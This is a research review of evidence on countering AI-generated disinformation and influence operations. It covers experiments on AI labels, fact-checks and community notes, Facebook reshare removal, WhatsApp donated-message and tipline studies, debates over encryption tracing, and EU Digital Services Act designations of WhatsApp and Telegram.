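AI-generated content is often easy to post without a label. Höltervennhoff and colleagues explain that most platforms ask users to declare realistic AI content themselves. Some also read C2PA metadata, a signed record of how a file was made, but a screenshot of the image removes it. An audit that uploads only AI images with intact metadata would therefore overstate how often an influence operation's images are labeled, so it would need to include screenshots and re-saved copies too. Users also have to notice the labels, and many people in the focus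 groups had not noticed any, even on platforms that used them.

#### AI labels, fact-checks and community notes

A label can also state that the claim is misleading. *No Easy Fix to Countering AI-Generated Visual Disinformation* (Weikmann, Tulin and colleagues, 2026) compared three sources for such a warning in an experiment with 1,018 people in the Netherlands. Each participant saw a post with one of ten fake images made with Grok, such as the Frisian Islands under water or refugees camping in a public park. The post carried an AI label, a fact-check label, a community note or no warning. All three warnings stated that the photo was AI-generated and the claim misleading, so they differed mainly in their apparent source. The averages below, on a scale from 1 to 7, come from Weikmann and colleagues' 2025 preprint.

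| Outcome | No warning | AI label | Fact-check label | Community note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility of the image | 3.72 | 3.50 | 3.46 | 3.33 |
| Agreement with the false claim | 3.07 | 2.84 | 2.76 | 2.69 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and the researchers describe the labels as ineffective across the two topics combined. That conclusion is a little too strong. All six averages were lower with a warning than without one, and if the warnings did nothing, credibility differences this large would arise by chance only about 7% of the time. The warnings seem more likely to have had a modest effect that the study was too small to confirm than to have had no effect.

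For fake images about immigration, the community note significantly reduced agreement with the false claim, from 3.31 to 2.56, a small-to-medium effect. It lowered the images' credibility most among people with strong anti-immigration views, who found them more credible to begin with. No warning had a significant effect for the climate images in the main analysis.

This is encouraging for notes, because influence operations often target people who already agree with them. But the researchers tested many combinations of topic, warning and attitude, and one of them could easily show a strong effect by chance. Participants also saw the note together with the post, unlike most readers on X, and had to stay on the page for at least 12 seconds.

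Weikmann and colleagues suggest that AI-generated images are harder to correct than text, but their experiment had no text-only posts for comparison. In an American experiment with 982 people, Hameleers and van der Meer (2026) compared text-only posts, AI-generated images and real videos taken out of context, and found that fact-checks reduced the credibility of all three about equally. AI images also rarely persuaded people more than the other formats. The weak Dutch results are therefore poor evidence that AI images are especially hard to correct.

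### AI labels on text

Operations such as Bad Grammar used AI mainly to write, so labels on text are at least as relevant. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) asked 1,601 Americans how much they supported one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes, before and after reading a message in favour of it written by GPT-4o. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

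The message raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The AI label made almost no difference, with an estimated gap of 0.11 points between the AI label and no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). The label could have removed up to about 18% of the message's effect, but probably not much more. Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief does not explain the result.

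The 9.74-point figure is less reliable than the comparison between labels. Every participant read a message, so the study had no control group to measure how much opinions would have changed without one. Some people may have guessed what the researchers wanted and adjusted their second answer. The researchers also chose policies on which few people had firm opinions, so a message about the war in Ukraine would probably move people less.

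The wording may have weakened the label's effect, since "an expert AI model" sounds like a recommendation. More importantly, the label disclosed that AI was used but not who was behind the post. A reader may not care that AI helped write a post about electricity bills, because ordinary people use AI too, but might care a great deal that the post came from a foreign government.

Other researchers have found that labels on AI content affect credibility, though not consistently. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, report that labels lowered perceived accuracy but had limited broader effects. The Debrief covered an experiment in which AI disclosure reduced the credibility of correct information and, unexpectedly, increased that of misinformation. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found the opposite effect on false claims with AI images.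 Until someone explains the difference, it would be unwise to assume that labels that work on images will also work on text.

### Removing reshared posts from Facebook

In all these experiments, the researchers decided what participants saw and then measured belief. During the 2020 US election, academics and Meta changed a feature on the live platform, so they could measure exposure as well. For three months, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues removed all reshared posts from the Facebook feeds of a random set of consenting users, while the rest kept their usual feeds (*Reshares on Social Media Amplify Political News*, 2023).

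Removing reshares was a large change, since R Street Institute's *How Much Do Re-shares on Social Media Change Beliefs or Opinions?* notes that they made up an estimated quarter of the posts people saw. Without them, users saw much less political news, and the share of content from untrustworthy sources fell by nearly a third. Users also clicked and reacted less.

The researchers found that removing reshares had no significant effect on users' political polarisation, trust in the media, belief in the legitimacy of the election or perception of the accuracy of various factual claims. The one clear change was that users without reshares knew less about the news. Guess explained in Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023) that more reshared content comes from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones, so removing all of it takes away more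 good information than bad.

This is direct evidence that a design feature can change what people see without detectably changing what they believe. The missing content may still have persuaded some people. Suppose 3% of users would have seen a particular false story, and seeing it raises the chance of believing it by two percentage points. Removing the story would lower belief across the whole group by 0.06 points. Princeton SPIA gives the sample as 23,000 users, while R Street counts 7,730 full respondents. Even with 23,000 people split evenly between two groups, a study could reliably detect only a difference of about one and a half points or more if a fifth of people believe the claim.

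*Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) partly answers this objection. It reports another experiment from the same election, in which users saw about 70% fewer posts in their feeds from sources that repeatedly published misinformation. The experiment again found no measurable effects, even among people who had previously seen a lot of such content. If the effect had only been too diluted to detect overall, it should have been easiest to find in that group.

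Meta's part in this research has drawn suspicion. In UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), a misinformation researcher warns that large platforms may use the study to clear themselves of blame. According to Princeton SPIA, Meta could reject a study design in the 2020 project only for legal, privacy or feasibility reasons, and the academic lead authors had the final say over what they published.

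The bigger limitation is that the researchers removed reshares from individual feeds but left the share button for everybody else. Participants' friends still saw viral posts and could talk about them, and posts still spread through millions of other users' reshares. If Facebook abolished resharing, R in the formula for reach would fall for every post, and people would probably start to write different posts. An experiment on individual users cannot measure either effect. This experiment also measured the average effect of reshared posts, most of which have nothing to do with influence operations.

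#### Feeds and advertisements

The same project tested Facebook's and Instagram's ranking algorithms by giving some users a feed that showed the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms but saw more political and untrustworthy content, and their political attitudes did not change significantly. Ranking by algorithm therefore seems to have reduced users' exposure to untrustworthy content on average. But because the test compared two ways of ordering feeds in 2020, it is a poor guide to whether TikTok's recommendations help an unknown account reach strangers.

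*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* describes a third change, in which researchers removed political advertisements from some users' feeds for six weeks before the election. They found no detectable effects on knowledge, polarisation, turnout or opinions of the candidates. Most presidential advertisements were aimed at the party's own supporters, who could not be persuaded much further. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion about posts from people and pages that share a user's politics.

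### Which features researchers have randomised

The experiments cover some features of social networks well and the main features of messaging apps hardly at all.

| Design feature | Randomised in these experiments? | Where | Outcomes measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reply that corrects a post | Yes | Mock WhatsApp threads and Facebook posts | Belief; willingness to share |
| AI labels, fact-check labels and notes | Yes | Mock posts and messages | Belief, credibility, persuasion |
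| Reshared posts in a user's feed | Yes | Live Facebook | Exposure, clicks, knowledge, attitudes |
| Ranked or newest-first feed | Yes | Live Facebook and Instagram | Exposure, time spent, attitudes |
| Political advertisements | Yes | Live Facebook and Instagram | Knowledge, attitudes, turnout |
| Recommendations for an unknown account | No | – | – |
| Forwarding limits | No, though researchers have simulated them | – | – |
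| Replies on or off in a broadcast channel | No | – | – |
| End-to-end encryption | No | – | – |

The experiments on replies varied what a reply contained, but not whether readers could reply. Allowing comments would also let in jokes, insults and automated propaganda, and might change what the administrator posted. The closest test, in Carney's *The Effect of Social Media on Voters* (2023), is a field experiment in party WhatsApp groups that aimed to separate the effect of the party's messages from that of members' own posts.

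A direct test on Telegram looks feasible. Administrators can close comments on individual posts, so a cooperative channel could randomly open or close comments on each new post and compare views and forwards. To measure belief, the researchers would also have to survey subscribers. They would need many channels, because readers who find the comments closed under one post may post their objections under the next. The administrators who agreed would probably be honest, since an influence operation has no reason to take part, so the results might not apply to deceptive channels.

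## Research inside encrypted messaging apps

No researcher has been able to turn end-to-end encryption on for half of an app's users and off for the other half. Researchers therefore have to infer its effect on influence operations from what it hides and from a small number of studies that used other means to access private chats.

Encryption prevents WhatsApp from reading a text or listening to a recording as it passes between two phones, so the company cannot run an AI detector on a cloned voice. It still knows which accounts exist, when they send messages and who belongs to which group. It can also read any message that a recipient reports, as *Tiplines to uncover misinformation on encrypted platforms* explains.

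| Defence | Does it work on encrypted messages? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting or demoting false messages | Only after a recipient reports them | The platform cannot read the rest |
| Notes and fact-check labels | No, unless the phone itself does the checking | The platform cannot match a claim to a message |
| Banning accounts that send in bulk | Yes | Accounts and timing are visible |
| Limits on group size | Yes | Membership is visible |
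| Forwarding limits and "forwarded" tags | Yes | The app on the phone can count forwards |
| Tiplines | Yes | A recipient chooses to pass the message on |

Generative AI is more useful for evading content filters than for evading bans on bulk senders. Rewriting a message 500 times can defeat a filter that looks for repeated text, but WhatsApp has no such filter for private messages. It can instead look for a new account that writes to 500 strangers in an hour, however the messages are worded. Rewording does evade the forwarding limits, because a rewritten message is new and has no history of forwards.

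### Encryption's effects on spread and on measurement

WhatsApp's smaller groups, forwarding limits and lack of a feed for private messages slow the spread of rumours, but an app without end-to-end encryption could have all three. A rumour posted in a WhatsApp group reaches as many people as one posted in a Telegram group of the same size, although only WhatsApp encrypts it end to end.

Encryption affects spread mainly by preventing the platform from blocking messages based on their content. How much this matters depends on whether the platform would otherwise block them. Telegram, for example, can read its public channels but leaves most disinformation there to the channels' administrators.

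The effect on measurement is much clearer. A Telegram channel post has a view counter, while nobody can look up how many people have seen a particular WhatsApp forward. If investigators find no AI-generated propaganda in private groups, there may be very little of it, or they may have lacked access to the right groups.

Anyone who joins an encrypted chat can read its messages. Many political WhatsApp groups have open invitation links, so both researchers and influence operators can join. *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections* (2025) cites an estimate that up to 13% of the images shared in such groups during India's 2019 election were false or misleading. But *Synopsis* (2025) points out that most WhatsApp messages are direct messages or go to small private groups, and that people in public groups probably censor themselves. So a percentage from public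 groups is a poor guide to what people share in family chats.

### Donated messages

Researchers can study private groups through data donation, in which a member agrees to share messages from their own phone, where they are already decrypted. Software can remove names and numbers first. However, the other members have not consented, and *Synopsis* warns that political conversations could put senders, donors and researchers at legal risk in some countries.

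Garimella's *Generative AI and Political Discourse* draws on more than a million pieces of content from over 1,000 WhatsApp groups, donated by about 400 people in three Indian villages. He focused on about 2,000 items that WhatsApp had tagged "forwarded many times" between August and October 2023, and had each one checked by hand. Fewer than a dozen, or under 0.6%, were AI-generated. The AI-generated items included pictures of a supposed new railway station in Ayodhya and a video of a muscular Hindu monk abusing Muslims.

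This is good evidence that AI images and videos were rare among the most-forwarded messages in those villages in 2023, but much weaker evidence about text. Garimella found no AI-written messages, but he acknowledges that they are hard to recognise. The sample would also miss operations that use AI to write many versions of the same claim, which is one of the main ways they use it. WhatsApp applies the tag once a message is at least five forwards away from its original sender. If an operator has a model write 500 versions of a claim and sends each to one group, the claim can reach all 500 groups without any version travelling far enough to enter the sample.

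#### Newer counts

During India's 2024 election, Garimella estimated that "maybe 1%" of the content his team had seen was AI-generated, according to Interaksyon's *‘Cheapfakes’, not deepfakes, spread election lies in India*. Fact-checkers reported that most fakes used simpler methods, such as editing footage or putting a false caption on real footage.

No comparable count for WhatsApp seems to have followed, and both figures are now old. On X, Chrysidis and colleagues found that the number of AI-generated images and videos with proposed notes had risen steadily, and faster in recent months, especially for video. BOOM, an Indian fact-checking organisation, reported 45 fact-checks in 2025 of deepfakes of prominent Indians, which it considers a coordinated campaign. Many appeared after India's military action against Pakistan that May. The share of AI-generated content on WhatsApp has probably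 grown too, because people bring in content from other platforms. But notes on X and published fact-checks depend on what people chose to check, so neither can replace a new sample of private messages.

False content of all kinds was far more common than AI content. *Global Patterns of Viral Content on WhatsApp* (2024) classed 26% of viral items in India, 30.5% in Indonesia and 10.5% in Colombia as misinformation. The Indian figure is twice the 13% from public groups, but it covers viral content of every type, while the 13% covers images, whether or not they went viral.

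#### What people forward

A larger set of donated messages provides better evidence of what spreads. Between April and September 2024, 3,127 people in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh donated 5.5 million messages from 4,818 groups, which Nemani and Garimella used in *Large-Scale Multimodal Content Analysis and Annotation with Vision-Language Models*. Only about 10% of the groups were explicitly political, yet politics was one of the most common subjects. About 1% of all messages carried the "forwarded many times" tag.

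| Subject | Text tagged as viral | Images tagged as viral | Videos tagged as viral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.10% | 1.43% | 10.32% |
| Religion | 0.33% | 0.86% | 2.81% |
| Health | 0.75% | 1.19% | 8.87% |
| Violence | 0.75% | 5.67% | 24.32% |

Political videos were about nine times as likely as political texts to have the tag. If the format itself causes the difference, cheap AI video should help an operation on WhatsApp more than cheap AI text. But the difference may also arise because professionals made the videos, or because people retype and edit texts, which restarts the forwarding count.

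Counting falsehoods in a dataset this size remains difficult. Nemani and Garimella tested whether AI models could replace human labellers. They used the F1 score, which is 1 when a classifier finds every relevant item and flags nothing else. The models scored 0.67 for political content but only 0.26 for misleading claims, or 0.54 after adjusting for how rare such claims are. Models newer than those of 2025 may do better. People also found the task hard, and the human labellers agreed only moderately with one another.

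Researchers can study how messages spread without analysing their content. *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp* (2025) analysed only metadata, such as forwarding scores, from more than 5 million donated messages. About 74,000 messages had been forwarded at least five times, and they appeared in 2,364 of the 5,953 groups (about 40%) over roughly four months. Such metadata can show how far a message travelled, but someone has to read the message to find out whether it was propaganda.

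### What tiplines reveal

A tipline also depends on recipients, but they submit suspicious messages one at a time. *Tiplines to uncover misinformation on encrypted platforms* examined one that ran on WhatsApp during India's 2019 election. The researchers used software that matches near-identical images and texts to compare the tips with messages from large public groups over the same period.

The tipline had received 67% of the images and 23% of the texts shared more than 100 times in the public groups. Published fact-checks and the social media posts they covered matched only 10% of the popular texts (12 of 119). Tips therefore gave fact-checkers a better view of what was popular on WhatsApp than watching open platforms did. The lower figure for texts matters for AI-generated propaganda because rewording would make texts even harder to match.

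The tipline also received about 80% of the most-shared tenth of images before they appeared in the public groups. Until then, these images had probably been passing between individuals and small groups. The early tips gave fact-checkers a chance to respond before an image spread widely, though the study did not measure whether they did.

Only a quarter of the 23,597 distinct images sent to the tipline matched anything in the public groups. Some of the rest presumably came from private chats that no researcher had joined. But tips do not show how many people saw an item. Forty people may forward the same recording because it reached four million phones, or because it circulated in one large office. People also send in what they already doubt, so the most convincing fakes may be missing. An operation could also flood a tipline with its own material, much as Operation Overload sends its fakes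 to newsrooms.

#### India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit

India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit ran a tipline for suspected AI content during the 2024 election. It verified audio and video and worked with 12 media organisations that wrote the fact-checks. The unit's account for the World Economic Forum (2024) describes fewer deepfakes but more videos altered with a synthetic soundtrack, and many simple edits. This fits Garimella's low estimate, although it reflects tipline submissions rather than what circulated.

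The unit also passed cases to ElevenLabs, a company that makes voice-cloning software, and ElevenLabs banned a number of users. WhatsApp could not have identified the cloned-voice recordings in private chats, but a tip from one recipient was enough for ElevenLabs to act while the messages stayed encrypted.

### What the people making propaganda say

Researchers can also interview people who produce political content and people who try to counter it. Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Propaganda*, interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India around the 2024 elections. In Taiwan they spoke to fact-checkers, officials, journalists and others who track manipulation. In India they also spoke to influencers, political consultants and advertisers.

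Most people on the defensive side had expected a wave of deepfakes but saw few. The researchers sorted the AI portrayals of politicians they found by whether viewers could tell that AI was involved and whether the portrayal was flattering.

| | Obviously AI | AI use hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Flattering** | "Soft fakes", such as a candidate's cloned voice singing | "Auth fakes", which the candidate authorised, such as a speech dubbed into another language |
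| **Hostile** | "Deep roasts", such as a filter that turns the user into an angry candidate | "Deepfakes", such as a speech altered to include a controversial statement |

Only the deepfakes match what the defenders had feared. An AI label would add little to a soft fake or a deep roast, because viewers already know the content is artificial. Ritwick Shrivastav, an Indian consultant, said he had deliberately made an image of a candidate "more cartoony", and that people who understood the message did not care whether it was real.

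Many of these uses are ordinary campaigning rather than influence operations, since nobody hid who was behind them. Two other practices come closer. In one, which Daepp and colleagues call "AIPasta", operators use a model to vary the wording of posts they would once have copied and pasted. An Indian influencer explained that fact-checkers notice a paid hashtag campaign if all the captions sound alike. People still did the posting because their labour was cheap, but they used ChatGPT to vary the captions. In the other, "precision propaganda", creators adapt a video to a narrow audience, for example by caste and occupation. Both would be hard to find in a sample of heavily forwarded messages.

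#### A market for distribution

According to Daepp and colleagues, campaigns evaded platforms' limits on group size and their bot detection by hiring influencers, paying content farms and messaging people directly on encrypted apps. The models of spread predicted that an operation would gain more by acquiring an audience than by writing more text, and these campaigns seem to have reached the same conclusion. Hiring an operation also carries risks, as one client found when she discovered that the accounts commenting on her behalf had also posted for the party she opposed.

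Garimella makes a similar argument about India's ruling party, the BJP, which spent more than a decade building teams that produce content and a network of WhatsApp groups to distribute it. The party has also used those groups to coordinate posts that push topics up Twitter's trending list. A party with such a network does not need AI to reach people, though AI might help it tailor messages. AI could help a new party catch up in producing content, but it would still lack the WhatsApp groups.

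Interviews are good evidence that a practice exists but not of its scale, and nobody in the study could count how many people read a direct message. The Indian creators also had reason to describe themselves as persuaders rather than deceivers, since several feared prosecution. Daepp and colleagues interviewed no creators in Taiwan, so their account of foreign operations there comes from people trying to detect them.

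### Correcting friends and relatives

Badrinathan and Chauchard tested mock WhatsApp threads in India and found that even a short expression of doubt in reply to a false message reduced belief in it. In a real group, the person who replies also has an ongoing relationship with the person they correct. Vaid (2025), in *How do Indians navigate WhatsApp misinformation?*, describes a 26-year-old in New Delhi whose close relationship with her uncle soured after he began forwarding false anti-Muslim messages to the family group. *Hidden Virality and the Everyday Burden of Correcting WhatsApp Mis- and Disinformation* (2025) treats correction as a burden that falls on ordinary users, because no moderator will do it for them.

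People in private groups may not use the reply function to correct false claims, even though a correction there would have the most influence. A stranger on X can object within minutes without risking a relationship, but a niece in a family group may decide that disputing a false claim about vaccines is not worth a quarrel at the next wedding. Mock-thread experiments cannot measure this reluctance because the researchers write the corrections themselves.

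WhatsApp's "forwarded" tags don't cause the quarrel, because the app adds them without accusing anyone. But in a British survey, only about 10% of people understood the tags as WhatsApp intended. A reader could take "forwarded many times" to mean that a message is popular, and so probably true or important. The tags are more useful to professionals. The 2019 tipline study cites the Spanish fact-checker Maldita.es, which found that they helped it decide which tips to check first.

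### Field experiments on WhatsApp

Two field experiments have changed what people saw on WhatsApp and measured what they believed afterwards. Before Brazil's 2022 presidential election, Ventura and colleagues asked a random group of users to stop opening images, videos and audio in the app. These users later recalled fewer of the false rumours that circulated during the campaign, but their beliefs did not become significantly more accurate and they were no less polarised.

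Removing reshared posts from Facebook had also clearly changed what people saw without detectably changing their attitudes. The Brazilian result is in some ways stronger, because so much of the political content on WhatsApp is images and videos. In the Indian donations, about 65% of political content was not text. But the Brazilian participants could still read text messages and talk to friends who had seen the videos, and a few weeks is a short time for a political opinion to change.

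In South Africa, Bowles and colleagues added corrections instead of removing rumours. They encouraged people to follow regular fact-checks, which arrived on WhatsApp over six months as short texts or podcasts. Participants learned what the fact-checks contained and became better at recognising new falsehoods the fact-checks had not covered, with short texts working best.

The experiments measured different things in different countries, so they don't show that adding corrections works better than removing falsehoods. The South African participants were also encouraged to keep reading. An ordinary fact-checking service has to attract its own readers, and those who sign up may be the people who need it least.

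Still, the South African result is encouraging for fact-checkers with a broadcast channel. A one-way feed lets them repeat corrections for months without replies disputing them, though it gives influence operations the same advantage. Neither experiment varied encryption, forwarding or replies, so they provide evidence about how messages affect recipients but not about the effects of app design.

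### The dispute over weakening encryption

Some governments want messaging companies to be able to trace or scan encrypted messages. India's 2021 internet rules require large messaging services to identify the first sender of a message when a court or the government orders it, and WhatsApp has challenged this in court.

The case for tracing senders is that some rumours get people killed, as those about child abductors did in India, and that a sender who cannot be found has no reason to be careful. Daepp and colleagues' interviews give the second point some support. Indian creators said fear of arrest had made them more cautious. Fact-checkers also saw fewer voice clones made with ElevenLabs after the company began charging one dollar a month, which tied each user to a payment account. Being identifiable seems to deter people within reach of the law.

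Tracing should deter foreign operations much less than domestic ones, because foreign operators can use disposable numbers and work from countries that will not prosecute them. It could lead to the wrong person, such as someone who copied a rumour from another app and was the first to post it on WhatsApp. Governments could also use it to trace leaked documents. Daepp and colleagues themselves warn that methods of verifying users could help suppress speech.

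Garimella argues that governments should not use generative AI as a reason to weaken encryption, because AI content was so rare in his 2023 sample. The argument would be weaker if a new count found far more. His other point has held up better. If organised distribution matters more than AI, a defence aimed at AI-generated content would leave most of the problem in place. He also concedes that encryption can hide the spread of AI content until it has reached many people.

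#### Checking messages on the phone

A phone can check a message after decrypting it, without sending it anywhere. Fact-checkers could publish a list of hashes (short fingerprints of known fakes), and the app would warn the user when an incoming image matched one. *Tiplines to uncover misinformation on encrypted platforms* estimates that such a system would catch at most about 40% of posts containing suspected misinformation in public groups, even if fact-checkers chose the right items and worked quickly. The researchers compare the system to antivirus software, with users choosing whose list to trust and what happens after a match.

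Whether this counts as weakening encryption depends on who controls the list and whether a match ever leaves the phone. A warning that only the recipient sees reveals nothing to the company. If a government could add entries and learn who had a matching image, the same software would become a surveillance tool. Critics object to building it at all because this could happen without users easily noticing.

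Generative AI also weakens the technical case for image fingerprinting. Fingerprints recognise near-copies of an image, so an operator who generates a new picture for each group would avoid a match. The 40% estimate uses data from 2019, when operators had no cheap way to do that.

Researchers are also looking for ways to measure trends without reading anyone's messages. *Synopsis* proposes a system that works on embeddings, as the detector for Telegram comments did, but keeps them encrypted. If it works at scale, public health officials or election monitors could learn that a claim was spreading without learning who sent it. This would solve part of the measurement problem but would not change how the claim spreads.

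### Public channels under EU law

Much of the argument over encryption does not apply to broadcast channels, because the companies can already read them. Similarly, the EU's Digital Services Act applies its rules for online platforms to services that spread information to the public, but not to private messaging.

On 26 January 2026, the European Commission designated WhatsApp a "very large online platform", a status for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. WhatsApp Channels had 51.7 million such users in the first half of 2025, according to Reuters' *EU to make WhatsApp more responsible for tackling harmful content* (2026). Agence Europe reports that the Commission first had to separate people who used channels from those who only sent private messages.

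The European Commission's *Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform* (2026) explains that the designation is based only on Channels and that private messages and calls remain excluded. Since mid-May 2026, WhatsApp has had to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include electoral manipulation. These rules therefore cover an influence operation's WhatsApp channel, but not the copy of a post that a follower forwards to a family group.

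Telegram has no such duty, although its channels work in much the same way. In its *User guidance for the EU Digital Services Act*, Telegram says the relevant parts of its service had "significantly fewer" than 45 million users as of February 2026. It still has to act on reports of illegal content, under the supervision of Belgium's regulator. The Commission did not include Telegram when it designated ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox in August 2026.

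#### Why the count matters

In *What a Growing Telegram Disinformation Network Reveals About the DSA*, Karadzic and Alvarado Rincón (2026) studied 19 Telegram channels in 19 languages that posed as local news outlets and spread pro-Kremlin propaganda. The network had more than 220,000 subscribers at its peak and under 100,000 by July. Each channel at one point passed 10,000 subscribers almost overnight, which suggests somebody bought them. The content was misleading but legal, so Telegram's duty to deal with illegal content did not apply.

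A designation would oblige Telegram to assess the risk from such networks, though not necessarily to remove them. Karadzic and Alvarado Rincón also compared the two companies' moderation. In the 180 days to 23 July 2026, Telegram recorded about 12,000 moderation decisions in the EU's database and WhatsApp Channels recorded more than 194,000. They point out that a higher number can reflect more user reports or the removal of too much content. WhatsApp's designation also may not explain the whole gap, since part of the period fell before its new duties began.

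The two companies' different treatment depends on how one counts users. Telegram reported 41 million users in February 2024 and has since stated only that it is below the threshold. Belgium's regulator told Euronews that different ways of counting active users give different totals (Kroet, 2024). Under the Commission's non-binding guidance, an active user is anyone exposed to a platform's content. Anyone can read a public Telegram channel without subscribing, so Karadzic and Alvarado Rincón doubt that Telegram's figure captures its full reach.

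Telegram's new feed could make that figure harder to defend. Telegram says in its EU guidance that it does not use algorithms to recommend content, but that stopped being true for Premium users on 2 December. If Telegram opens the feed to everyone, it will show people public channels they never looked for, and each of those people would count toward the figure under the Commission's definition.
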